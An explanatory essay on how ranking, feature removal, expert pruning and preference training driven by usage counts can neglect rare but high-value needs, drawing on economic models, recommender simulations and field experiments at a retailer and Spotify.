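# Optimizing on usage signals and the neglect of rare but important needs

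## What usage signals measure and what they miss

Companies that run websites, apps and AI systems rely on usage signals to decide what to recommend, maintain or shut down. A usage signal is any record of behaviour used in this way, such as clicks, time spent, daily users or ratings. These signals are easy to collect, cover everyone who uses the product, and often give a fair picture of what people want. Rare needs make up a small share of recorded use, because few people have them or because people have them seldom, but some matter a great deal to the people who have them. A company that cuts whatever is used least may cut these too. Whether this happens predictably or only occasionally is an empirical question.

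### Four decisions that run on counts

Ranking is where most people meet usage signals. A social network or video site has far more to show than anyone can look at, so software predicts which items a person will click, watch or share and puts those at the top. The usual target is engagement: the total amount of interaction with a product, usually clicks, viewing time or return visits. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who drew on a workshop with participants from seven platforms. The platforms have a reason for this. Several of them kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time there and came back less. (That result is itself about usage, so it can't settle whether the users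 were worse off.)

Companies also use counts to decide which features, products or services to retire. A product team checks how many people opened a feature last month. If the number is below a usage threshold, the feature becomes a candidate for removal, and someone has to argue for keeping it.

Engineers can do something similar to shrink a large language model. Many of these models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Engineers can run the model on sample text, count how often the router picks each expert, and delete the ones it picks least. This method is simple but ignores the experts' outputs, according to *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026). One of the alternatives in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts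 Language Models* (2026) averages the size of an expert's contribution over only the text on which that expert was active. This makes it more likely that engineers will keep an expert that rarely runs but contributes a lot when it does.

The last decision is what to train an AI model to do. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick the better of two answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. A way of answering that most raters mildly dislike but a few people badly need can gradually disappear from the model without anyone deleting it.

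### What a count records

All of this assumes that behaviour is a decent stand-in for what people want, need or value, which according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) is an imperfect assumption. Sometimes the stand-in points the wrong way. During an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. People searched again because the first search had failed, and they clicked more advertisements because the advertisements now looked good by comparison. Kohavi's team explained the puzzle by splitting the count into its parts:

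queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries goes up when users have more sessions, which suggests that they like the service and come back. It also goes up when they make more queries per session, which may just mean that they can't find what they came for.

Other common counts have the same ambiguity. In *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a paper from Google, Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu (2010) pointed out that page views for a feature may rise because people like it or because a confusing layout has them clicking around to find a way out. They added that the number of weekly users could in theory keep growing even if every user left each week, as long as more new ones arrived.

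A count can also be accurate and still be a poor measure of how strongly someone prefers something. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a television recommender built entirely on viewing records. They observed that a viewer may watch her favourite film only once but watch a series she quite likes every week. They therefore treated the number of viewings, r, as a measure of confidence that the viewer likes the programme at all, and set that confidence to 1 + αr, with α = 40 working well in their tests. With that value, a film watched once gets a confidence of 41 and a series watched twenty times gets 801. The method weights errors by confidence, so an error about the series counts about twenty times as much as the same error about the film. This weighting is sensible for predicting what someone will watch, but it doesn't measure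 how much she would miss the film or the series.

### How a use can be rare and valuable

Value per use is how much worse off a person would be, on one occasion, without that use. A use can have a low count but a high value per use in four ways.

Sometimes a few people depend every day on a feature that most people never use. A screen reader may run all day for one customer in a thousand and hardly show in the usage totals. Smaller differences in what people use are common in large programs. In *Bloat*, McGrenere (2000) went through 265 Microsoft Word functions with 53 users and found that the average person used 27% of them. Only 12 functions were used regularly by more than three quarters of the group, and people differed in which functions they didn't use.

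Sometimes nearly everyone needs a feature, but only once in several years. Account recovery after losing a phone is an example. If every user needs it once in five years, then about one user in 1,800 needs it on an average day, and fewer than 2% in an average month. A dashboard that covers the last thirty days will make the feature look marginal. Product designers know about this pattern. *How To Measure The Impact Of Features* (Friedman, 2025) describes a framework by Adrian Raudaschl with a category for features that have little repeat use and high satisfaction, which people may seldom need but find extremely effective when they do.

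A service can also matter to people who never use it, as a lifeboat does. Economists define option value as what people would pay to keep a service available in case they need it, beyond what they expect to gain from using it. In *Option Demand Revisited*, Krashinsky (1987) found flaws in the original argument for option value but kept the concept.

Some uses leave little trace because they succeed so quickly. Someone who searches for a train time, reads it at the top of the results page and closes the window has clicked on nothing. Researchers call this "good abandonment", and Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, tried to measure it at Microsoft by having trained judges review whole search sessions, including video recordings. The judges rated 53.2% of 1,895 searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of 5,009 searches with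 a click unsuccessful. The team deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for search in general, but they show that a search without a click can still succeed. In one of the team's experiments, a new ranking model improved the click measures, which on their own would have suggested a clear gain, but the estimated number of good abandonments fell.

### Count times value

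The arithmetic behind the whole worry fits in a small table. Suppose a company can keep only one of two features.

| | Uses per year | Value per use | Total value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| Feature B | 2,000 | $200 | $400,000 |

By count, A leads B 500 to 1, but B is worth four times as much. A company that drops B because of its low count gives up $400,000 of value a year to keep $100,000.

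Now suppose a use of B is also worth 10 cents. B's total drops to $200 a year, and ranking by count is right by a huge margin. The two features tie when a use of B is worth $50, which is 500 times the value of a use of A. In general, ranking by count is correct unless the less-used feature's value per use is higher by a larger factor than its count is lower. If no use of any feature is worth more than ten times as much as any other, ranking by count can easily be wrong when two counts differ by a factor of two, but not when they differ by a factor of a hundred.

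Counting uses therefore works well when each use has roughly equal value, but it is hard to find out how often that condition fails, because usage logs don't record value. A click is weak evidence of how much a person values the thing clicked, according to *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). Companies can ask people directly, and Cunningham and colleagues note that surveying a random sample avoids a bias in engagement data, where a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity. They also report that few people use the controls for muting or hiding content, but that when people do, their choices agree well with survey answers and measures of quality, so this signal is informative despite its low count.

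### Choosing the denominator

Teams usually report usage as a share, which depends on the denominator they choose, such as all users or only those who were able to use the feature. For example, a product might have a million users, of whom 20,000 have the problem that a certain feature solves. If 15,000 of those can find the feature and run it on their device, and 12,000 use it, its usage share is 1.2% of all users, 60% of the people with the problem, or 80% of the people with the problem who were able to use it. Under a usage threshold of 5% of all users, the feature is a candidate for removal. Friedman would call it a success, since by his account a feature for a problem that affects 10% of users does well if half to three quarters of that group adopt it, which is 5% to 7.5% of all users.

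Using the broad denominator means counting everyone who didn't use a feature as someone who didn't want it. Hu and colleagues warned against reading their television data this way, since a person who didn't watch a programme may never have heard of it or may have been unable to watch. If a company hides a feature three menus deep, its low share partly reflects how hard it is to find.

Someone determined to defend a feature can make it look successful by choosing a narrow enough denominator, since every feature has a 100% share among the people who use it. A high share of a small group may also be few people, as 60% of 20,000 is only 12,000. The share among people with the problem shows whether the feature serves its purpose, but its total value depends on how often people use it and how much each use is worth.

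### Three tests for a removal

Not every removal of a little-used feature is an example of the harm at issue. Three questions sort the cases.

Little-used features are often removed for reasons other than their low use. In *Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps*, Nayebi, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) asked 141 people who build apps an open question about what influences them when they plan to remove something. Maintenance problems, including bugs, came up in 64.5% of the answers, user feedback in 61%, and adoption rates in 26.2%. The percentages are rough, because the respondents came through the researchers' contacts and social media and were describing their habits in general, but they give reason not to assume by default that low use caused a removal. The motives also combine, since a bug that gets repaired in a feature with many users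 may lead to the removal of a feature with few.

A feature is worth keeping if its value exceeds the cost of keeping it. Most of that cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many people use the feature. It includes security fixes, testing on each new device, and staff who still understand the code. If feature B has a fixed cost of $150,000 a year, its $400,000 of value justifies keeping it. If the fixed cost is $500,000, removing B is right, even though B is worth more than A and removing it ends 2,000 uses a year.

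*Was there an adequate substitute?* A substitute is another way to meet the same need after a feature or service is removed. If B's users can get the same result elsewhere with extra trouble worth a dollar each time, they lose $2,000 a year in total when B is removed, not $400,000. Companies can check for substitutes before they remove something. Rodden and colleagues describe how Google's map service once offered both a split search box, with separate fields for "what" and "where", and a single box for everything. The team gave some users only the single box, compared error rates, and found that people adapted. Google could then drop the split box with some confidence. The test covered search errors, though, and a need that comes up once in five years would hardly appear in a short trial.

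A removal is a clear example of the harm only if the answers are yes, yes and no.

### Why a list of losses is not enough

Stories about useful things that companies removed because few people used them are easy to collect, but even if every story passed all three tests, the collection would not show that counting usage *predictably* leads to such removals. In political science, scholars made this kind of mistake when they looked at a handful of fast-growing countries, including South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept organised labour weak, and concluded that weak labour helps growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored a much larger set of developing countries and found almost no relationship between the two, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. She argued that the earlier scholars, by studying only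 the successes, had collected half of the information they needed.

Judging usage counts as a guide to removal also requires counting the low-use features that companies removed without harm. Suppose forty removals each took away something important. If the companies removed fifty low-use features in total over the same period, their rule was reckless. If they removed four thousand, it went wrong once in a hundred times, and another rule might do no better. Even then, one very large loss can outweigh the savings from the other ninety-nine removals, so the size of the losses matters as well as their number.

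Complaints are a poor guide to how feature removals affect users. Nayebi and colleagues also surveyed 297 app users. Only about 17% said they often or sometimes leave a review after an app drops a feature, while about 64% said they at least sometimes look for another app. So some real losses never reach the company as complaints. But nearly half of the respondents said removals had not changed how they use their apps.

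It is also hard to tell in advance which removals are harmless. In McGrenere's study, 42 of the 265 functions were not used by any of the 53 participants, and she recommended eliminating unused functions. But if 1% of all users rely on a function, more than half of random samples of 53 people would include none of them, and her sample was not random. For a program with 100 million users, that 1% is a million people. Only 13 of her participants wanted the functions they didn't use removed, while 24 preferred to have them hidden.

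## Economic and mathematical models of cutting by count

Economists and computer scientists have built several mathematical models that show the conditions under which counting usage leads companies to remove something valuable. In some, the cause is that every click counts the same, whatever it is worth. In others, the cause is that everyone is charged one price, or that badly served users leave and drop out of the data. The models can't establish how often companies remove something valuable.

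### Popular items and niche items

Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar built the model that comes closest to the problem of rare needs, in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. A user visits a platform repeatedly, sees two items each time, and picks one or neither. Items are either popular or niche. Every user gets the same positive base value from a popular item. For a niche item, a share p of users (fans) get a base value of (1 − p)/p, and everyone else gets −1. If 1% of users are fans, the item's base value is 99 for them and −1 for the other 99%, which averages to zero.

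Tastes vary from visit to visit, so the model adds a random amount to the base value of each item, and also to the value of leaving without choosing, which has a base value of zero. The user picks whichever option has the highest total. Economists use this choice rule widely because it gives simple formulas. If the two items have base values a and b, then:

chance that the user picks an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

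average value of the visit = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks something, and utility is the total value the user gets. Suppose a popular item has a base value of 1 and 1% of users are fans. On a single visit, the platform can show two popular items or one of each type.

| | Two popular items | One of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fan picks an item | 0.845 | almost 1 |
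| Chance that another user picks an item | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| **Average engagement** | **0.845** | **0.758** |
| Value of the visit to a fan | 1.86 | 99 |
| Value of the visit to another user | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| **Average utility** | **1.86** | **2.38** |

Showing one of each type cuts engagement by about 10% and raises average utility by 28%. The gain goes entirely to the fans, and the other 99% of users are slightly worse off.

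Engagement doesn't reflect the size of the fans' gain because it counts at most one pick per visit. Fans already pick something on 84.5% of visits when they see only popular items, so serving them perfectly can raise that rate by at most 15.5 percentage points, whether a niche item is worth 9 or 9,000 to them. Even if fans picked an item on every visit, the mixed page would have higher single-visit engagement only if they made up more than 36% of users.

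A platform that expects users to return has a reason to experiment, since it can find out who the fans are and serve them better later. The model gives each visit δ times the weight of the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. A platform with δ = 0 considers only the present visit, and one with δ = 0.99 looks roughly a hundred visits ahead. The paper's first theorem is that for any δ below 1, if the share of fans is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, and so never finds out who its fans are.

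Besbes and his co-authors studied an alternative that starts every user on the mixed page and tracks what they pick. Once a user's choices make them less likely to be a fan than they seemed at the start, the platform shows them only popular items. When fans are very rare, one visit without a niche pick is enough to trigger the switch. Users who aren't fans pick the niche item about 9% of the time, so they see the mixed page 1.1 times on average. As the share of fans approaches zero, this trial lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3% at δ = 0. At δ = 0.99, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%.

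The formulas also imply that the conflict disappears once a niche is large enough. At δ = 0.99, the trial raises engagement if fans make up more than about 0.6% of users, because each fan keeps coming back and picking something. At δ = 0.999, the threshold is about 0.06%. A patient platform that optimizes only for clicks would therefore still look for most niche audiences and neglect only the smallest.

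The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that a niche item is worth more to each fan when there are fewer fans, which need not hold. The model sets this value at (1 − p)/p, so if one user in a million is a fan, the item is worth 999,999 to that person. Multiplied by the number of fans, the total is always about one unit per user on the platform, which is where the 53% comes from. Suppose instead that a niche item is worth 10 to a fan however few fans there are. With 1% fans, the mixed page then lowers average utility on a single visit from 1.86 to 1.49, and an item would have to be worth about 47 to a fan to break even. A very patient platform would still gain from the trial, but only about 4% with 1% fans and 0.4% with 0.1%.

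Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that starts with no information about users' tastes, with niche values spread over a continuous range. It shows both types for a fixed number of visits, then shows only the type the user picked more often. They found the same pattern when few users liked the niche type and those few valued it highly. But they again held the average niche value at zero, so users who liked the niche type valued it more when there were fewer of them.

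Two other simplifications make the trial look easier than it would be in practice. The model has only one niche type, but a real catalogue may have thousands, and trying a thousand of them on one person at 1.1 visits each would take about 1,100 visits. The model also assumes that fans like niche items on every visit. Someone who needs account recovery once in five years would ignore it during the trial, and the platform would conclude that they didn't need it. Only field experiments can show how well exploration works on real platforms.

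### Time spent and benefit

Usage counts can mislead a platform even if all its users are alike. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which sees only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who watches a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and can't tell whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

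In their model, a person looks at one item after another. Each item takes time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere, and gives a value v for as long as the person is still getting something out of the session. After each item there is a chance q that this continues. Once it ends, a thoughtful person would leave, but impulse keeps them going with a chance m after each item. On average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

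net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − m/(1 − m)

The impulse term increases the number of items viewed and reduces the benefit by the same amount. With v = 3, q = 0.5 and no impulse, the person views 2 items and gains 4 units. If the platform moves towards content with m = 0.8, the person views 6 items and gains nothing. Beyond that point they are better off not visiting, so engagement climbs steadily until they abruptly quit. Better content, with a higher q, also makes sessions longer, so the platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether q or m has risen.

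Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content that maximises time differs from the content that maximises benefit, the time-maximising content must either have a stronger pull on impulse or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short, simple one would have been enough. Suppose the short tutorial has 2 clips worth 4 units each and the long one has 10 clips worth 1.5 each. After subtracting 1 unit per clip for the viewer's time, the short tutorial has a net benefit of 6 and the long one 5. A ranking by viewing time would still put the long tutorial first, because people watch five times as many clips, even though impulse plays no part.

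This model shows that counting minutes of use is biased against anything that solves a problem quickly. Many rare needs call for quick solutions. For example, a person recovering an account or looking up what to do about a burn wants to be finished as soon as possible. The model doesn't include minorities, though, so it can't show that platforms neglect them.

Kleinberg's team also found that maximising time gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if no content appeals much to impulse and all content is worth roughly the same per item. For example, if impulse plays no part, every item's value lies within 0.1 of a common level, and the best session has 10 items, users lose at most 2 units of value. Counting uses works under much the same condition, when each use has roughly equal value.

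The problem can get worse when creators respond to the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort, and users dislike them. In some cases, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than a random choice among the items they would accept, because under random choice a trick brings its creator nothing extra. Immorlica and colleagues found support in Twitter data for one prediction of the model, that higher-quality posts also contain more tricks, but the comparison with random recommendations remains theoretical.

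### One price for everyone

Prices carry some information that clicks don't, since people won't pay $50 for something worth 10 cents to them. But a purchase shows only that the buyer values the product at its price or more. The economist Michael Spence pointed out in 1975 that a monopoly therefore can't learn from prices how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. It has reason to set quality to suit the customers on the verge of leaving.

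Suppose an app has 1,000 subscribers paying $10 a month. For 900 of them the app is worth exactly $10, so any price rise would drive them away. For the other 100 it is worth $30, and $15 of that comes from one specialised feature. The feature is therefore worth $1,500 a month in total, and it costs $500 a month to maintain. If the company drops it, the app is still worth $15 to those 100 people, so they stay. The company saves $500 a month without losing any subscribers, while its users lose $1,500 a month in value. A test that compared cancellation rates with and without the feature would find no difference.

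The company can also make the opposite mistake and add a feature that costs more than it is worth. If a feature were worth $1 a month to each of the 900 and nothing to the 100, the company could add it and raise the price to $11 for everyone. It would earn an extra $1,000 from a feature worth $900, so it might add the feature even at a cost of $950. If the people with the rare need were the ones about to cancel, the company would have good reason to look after them. By Spence's argument, the company would neglect customers who are unlikely to leave, and these may be many or few.

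A year later Spence showed that fixed costs can prevent a worthwhile product from existing at all. Suppose 100 people would pay $500 a year for a piece of specialist software and another 900 would pay $40. The software is worth $86,000 a year to them in total ($50,000 plus $36,000), and its fixed cost is $60,000 a year. It earns $50,000 at a price of $500 and $40,000 at a price of $40. No single price covers the cost, so the company closes it, although it is worth $26,000 a year more than it costs. A product with the same fixed cost that 10,000 people value at $7 a year each would earn $70,000 and survive, despite being worth less. A market with one price per product therefore favours products that everyone values about equally over those that a few people value very highly.

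Dixit and Stiglitz gave the general test in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977). A product is worth making if its revenue plus its consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid beyond what they did pay, covers its cost. A company receives the revenue but not the surplus. Selling the software in two editions, at $500 and $40, would bring in the full $86,000 if the company could stop the 100 from buying the $40 edition. An advertising-funded company that earns $5 a year per user would get only $5,000 a year from those 1,000 users, whatever the software is worth to them.

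Markets can also keep too many products. If a new product mostly takes customers from a very similar one, its revenue is greater than the value it adds, and users would lose little if it were removed. Low revenue, like a low usage count, is a stronger reason to remove a product when there is a good substitute.

### When sellers pay the platform

Many large marketplaces earn their money from sellers, which gives them a different reason to hold back niche products. *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) models a platform that takes a share of sellers' profits and decides which offers buyers see. Niche sellers have a high-quality good that only some buyers value, while mass-market sellers have a more ordinary good that every buyer values.

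A niche seller can charge the most when a buyer sees no rival offer. If a buyer sees on average n niche offers that she values, the chance that she sees exactly one is n × e⁻ⁿ, which is highest when n = 1. As n rises above 1, niche sellers increasingly have to undercut one another, which helps buyers but reduces the profits that the platform shares in. If each buyer sees 50 offers and values one niche offer in ten, the platform earns the most by showing about ten niche offers and filling the rest with mass-market ones, even if buyers would be better off with only niche offers.

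Cai and colleagues fitted the model to data on product search at Amazon and text search at Google. They estimated that buyers get 63% less at Amazon and 44% less at Google than they would under the best allocation. These estimates assume that buyers can't leave. Cai and colleagues also calculated them from demand shares and relevance ratings, without directly measuring what buyers gained or lost, so the estimates depend on the model being right about how the platforms earn money.

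The loss shrinks when buyers can leave, because a platform without buyers has nothing to offer sellers. If enough buyers would leave, the platform shows as many niche offers as buyers would want. Buyers don't get the same effect by searching harder, because the platform fills nearly all the extra attention with mass-market offers.

### Groups that leave and stop counting

Leaving protects users only if the platform notices who is going and why. A system that simply retrains on whoever remains can react in the opposite way. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this possibility for machine-learning systems such as speech recognisers. Engineers usually train such systems to make the average error as small as possible, so a group that supplies 5% of the data has 5% of the influence. If the group gets worse service,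 more of its members leave, it supplies less data, and its influence falls again. For each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the error for that group rises, and these differences build up over time. If 1,000 new users join each group every round, a group that keeps 50% of its users each round settles at 2,000, and one that keeps 99% settles at 100,000.

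In one of the paper's examples, the process starts from perfect equality. Half the users want a setting at −1 and half want it at +1, but the system must choose one value for everybody, so it chooses the average, 0, which serves both groups equally badly. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards that group, its error falls, more of its members stay, and the average moves further. Each round multiplies the group's lead by s + 2d, where s is the share of users who stay and d is how much that share drops for each extra unit of error. In the example both are about 0.37, so the lead grows by about 10% a round until the system serves one group almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. If d were 0.2, the multiplier would be 0.77 and the lead would shrink towards zero.

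Whether a group keeps shrinking therefore depends on how readily people leave over errors, and on how much improving service for one group worsens it for the other. Hashimoto's team also simulated a system that sorts points into two classes with a straight line. Two groups began with 1,000 users each. One line could serve both well, but the best line for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. After 500 rounds, the system had almost no data from one group and served it badly. By then the average error looked good, and anyone checking usage shares would have concluded that hardly anybody needed the system to work for that group.

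To address this, the team changed what the system optimises. Their training method ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones, without requiring data on who belongs to which group. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that ordinary training lost. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that mislabelled or malicious data also produces large errors, so the method may fit noise.

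The researchers then tested the idea on people, using an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They built ten versions, varying the mix of dialects and the training method, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers who had each retyped ten tweets. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. When the team fed the answers into the model, the new method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. The workers' comments suggested that they cared more about the system completing slang than common words. Completing slang is therefore a small, direct example of a rarer use with a higher value per use, yet ordinary training gives the most weight to common words.

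The test is weaker evidence about departures, because the workers retyped other people's tweets, whatever dialect they spoke themselves, and nobody left a service. People who are treated worse don't always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) checked whether drivers on an online platform had stopped using it, based on whether they had received any new reviews by December 2018. Newcomers were more likely to stop than established drivers, but the study found no evidence that this gap was wider for minority drivers. The odds of stopping were an estimated 5% lower for minority newcomers than for other newcomers. Drivers who offer rides have different reasons to stay than people whose speech recogniser keeps failing, but the result is still a reason not to assume that poorly served users will always leave.

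People's reasons for leaving also differ between systems. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users of a speaker-verification system as staying if it identifies them correctly, and loan applicants as staying if the lender approves them. A lender that equalised its error rates across groups might therefore still lose a group whose applications it rejected more often.

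A small group can lose influence even if nobody leaves. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) compares a model trained on everyone with one trained as if the minority did not exist, and gives an upper limit on how much the two can differ at any point in training. The limit depends on how much the minority's data contributes relative to the majority's. When that contribution is very small, the two models can be nearly identical, so a single round of training may be enough to neglect the group. Departures would then widen the existing gap.

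### When the models predict no loss

The models also imply that a low fixed cost is one condition under which rare needs survive. If keeping a feature costs next to nothing, even a few uses a year justify it. A low fixed cost protects rarely used items from removal more than from low ranking, because a platform that can cheaply store a million videos can still show only a few on a screen.

Good personalisation deals with the ranking problem. If the platform in the model of popular and niche items could identify the fans, it could show them niche items and leave everyone else's page unchanged, which would raise both engagement and utility. In the autocomplete example, a system that adapted to each writer's dialect would no longer have to serve one group at the expense of the other. But personalisation needs data about its users, and a group with a rare need supplies little of it.

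Products also survive if users can pay what each use is worth to them, because revenue then equals total value and any product worth more than its fixed cost covers that cost. This avoids a loss of total value, but if the company charges each person the full value, people with the rare need keep none of the benefit. This pricing also measures worth by what people can afford. Someone who depends on a screen reader and has little money may be able to pay only a small part of what it is worth to them.

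The remaining condition is a platform that values long-term engagement and tries niche items. Trying them reduces engagement very little, and later engagement makes up for the loss for all but the smallest audiences. This works for tastes that show up on most visits, but not for needs that rarely arise, such as account recovery.

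## Simulations and field experiments with recommender systems

Researchers have tested whether recommender systems crowd out rarely chosen items, both in simulations and on real users. In most simulations, attention becomes concentrated on popular items. The field experiments have conflicting results, largely because they compare different things, and hardly any measure how much using an item is worth to the person.

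### How an item drops out of sight

A recommender system learns mostly from how people react to the items it has shown them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this as a closed feedback loop in which even small distortions compound over time. An item can drop out of sight in four steps:

1. The system shows the item to few people.
2. Few people can react to it, so the system gathers little data.
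3. From the few reactions it has, the system predicts low engagement.
4. It ranks the item lower, and even fewer people see it.

Suppose 10% of viewers would finish each of two videos. The system shows each video to 20 people. Three of them finish the first video and one finishes the second, so the system estimates completion rates of 15% and 5%. If it now shows only the first video, the estimate for that video will soon fall to about 10%, which is still higher than 5%. The estimate for the second video stays too low because the system collects no new data to correct it.

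The risk is greater for items that few people want, because a small trial can easily miss everyone who needs them, and the system then records only failures.

### What the simulations assume

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each picked one item per step, with ten new items added each time. They compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained the methods only once, users' choices became slightly more alike for a while and then returned to the level seen under the ideal system. When they retrained the methods at every step, on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal system, with no matching gain in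 how much users valued what they picked. The users who got the least value generally converged the most.

These results depend on how the simulated users choose. Each user multiplies an item's value by a factor that shrinks further down the list, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if its value is more than six times as high. Chaney and colleagues got similar results with other versions of this factor, but in every version the ranking strongly influences what users pick.

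*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people as the starting point for a simulation. Over 20 rounds, simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, and three recommendation methods were retrained on the enlarged records. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the lists covered less of the catalogue. Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes shifted further than men's.

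The simulated users picked films purely by position in the list, so someone who disliked action films would still accept one that ranked high enough. With that rule, recorded tastes can hardly avoid drifting towards whatever the system recommends. The paper's formal argument has a similar weakness. If the data contain D choices, and a round adds K choices of films that are more popular than the existing average by an amount θ, then:

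rise in average popularity = K × θ / (D + K)

With a million existing choices, 10,000 new ones and θ = 100 ratings, the average rises by about one rating per film. It keeps rising in every round as long as θ is positive, which is an assumption of the argument. If a system recommended less popular films than people already chose, the average would fall.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used a more realistic set-up. They took purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm, simulated two years with monthly retraining, and compared eight recommendation methods. They also varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if people choose every item equally often and close to 1 if nearly all choices go to a few items.

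On the Amazon data, one method raised the Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. The changes were much smaller on the Last.fm data. Another method, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, moved some attention towards niche items on both datasets. Whether and how much a feedback loop concentrates attention therefore depends on the method and the market.

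Under the recommendation method that concentrated purchases the most, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86% when simulated users followed 80% of recommendations instead of 20%. Outlets come close to a rare need, because people seldom buy one but need one when theirs breaks. However, the simulation fixes how many things each person buys and lets recommendations influence which ones. It may therefore replace an outlet with coffee even when a real shopper would search for the outlet.

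Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's choices became less varied over the two years at every setting. This happened even when nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. The simulated users' own choice rule draws 80% of their options from items that are popular with everyone or that they have often chosen before, which narrows their choices even without a recommender.

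### Experiments at a retailer, Spotify and Netflix

Field experiments replace these choice rules with real people. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. On product pages, one smaller group saw a panel listing what other people had viewed, and another saw a panel listing what other people had bought.

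Purchases became more concentrated with both panels. With the panel based on purchases, the best-selling subcategory's share of all purchases rose from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's combined share rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Rarely bought products also gained views and sales in absolute terms, and lost share only because popular products gained more.

Suppose a shop sells 100 niche items and 900 popular ones a week, and recommendations raise these numbers to 105 and 1,000. The niche share falls from 10% to 9.5%, even though the shop sells five more niche items. For people with a rare need, the number sold matters more than the share. But the share matters if the shop uses it to decide what to stop selling, because a product's sales can grow while its share falls below the cutoff.

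The evidence for the absolute gain is weaker than the evidence for concentration. Only 3,923 of the users in the panel groups bought anything. Lee and Hosanagar tested the gain by comparing running totals of sales, which aren't independent observations, so the test probably overstates how certain the result is. They found no consistent change in the variety of what each person bought, but most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks.

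An experiment at Spotify gave nearly the opposite result. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the subscribers' home screens included a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. For about half of the subscribers, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

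The personal recommendations raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories per listener was 11.5% lower. Variety across listeners rose by 6.0%, meaning their tastes differed more from the group average. Streams also spread more evenly over the catalogue, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

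The entire increase in listening came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts. The personalized list therefore reached people who were not interested in the popular list, as one would hope for users with unusual tastes. The effects faded quickly after the test, when Spotify also temporarily removed the shelf.

Much of the conflict between the two experiments comes from what their comparison groups saw. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of hits, which itself concentrates listening. Personal recommendations could concentrate listening more than showing no recommendations does, but less than showing a list of hits does. Some Spotify users saw neither list, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

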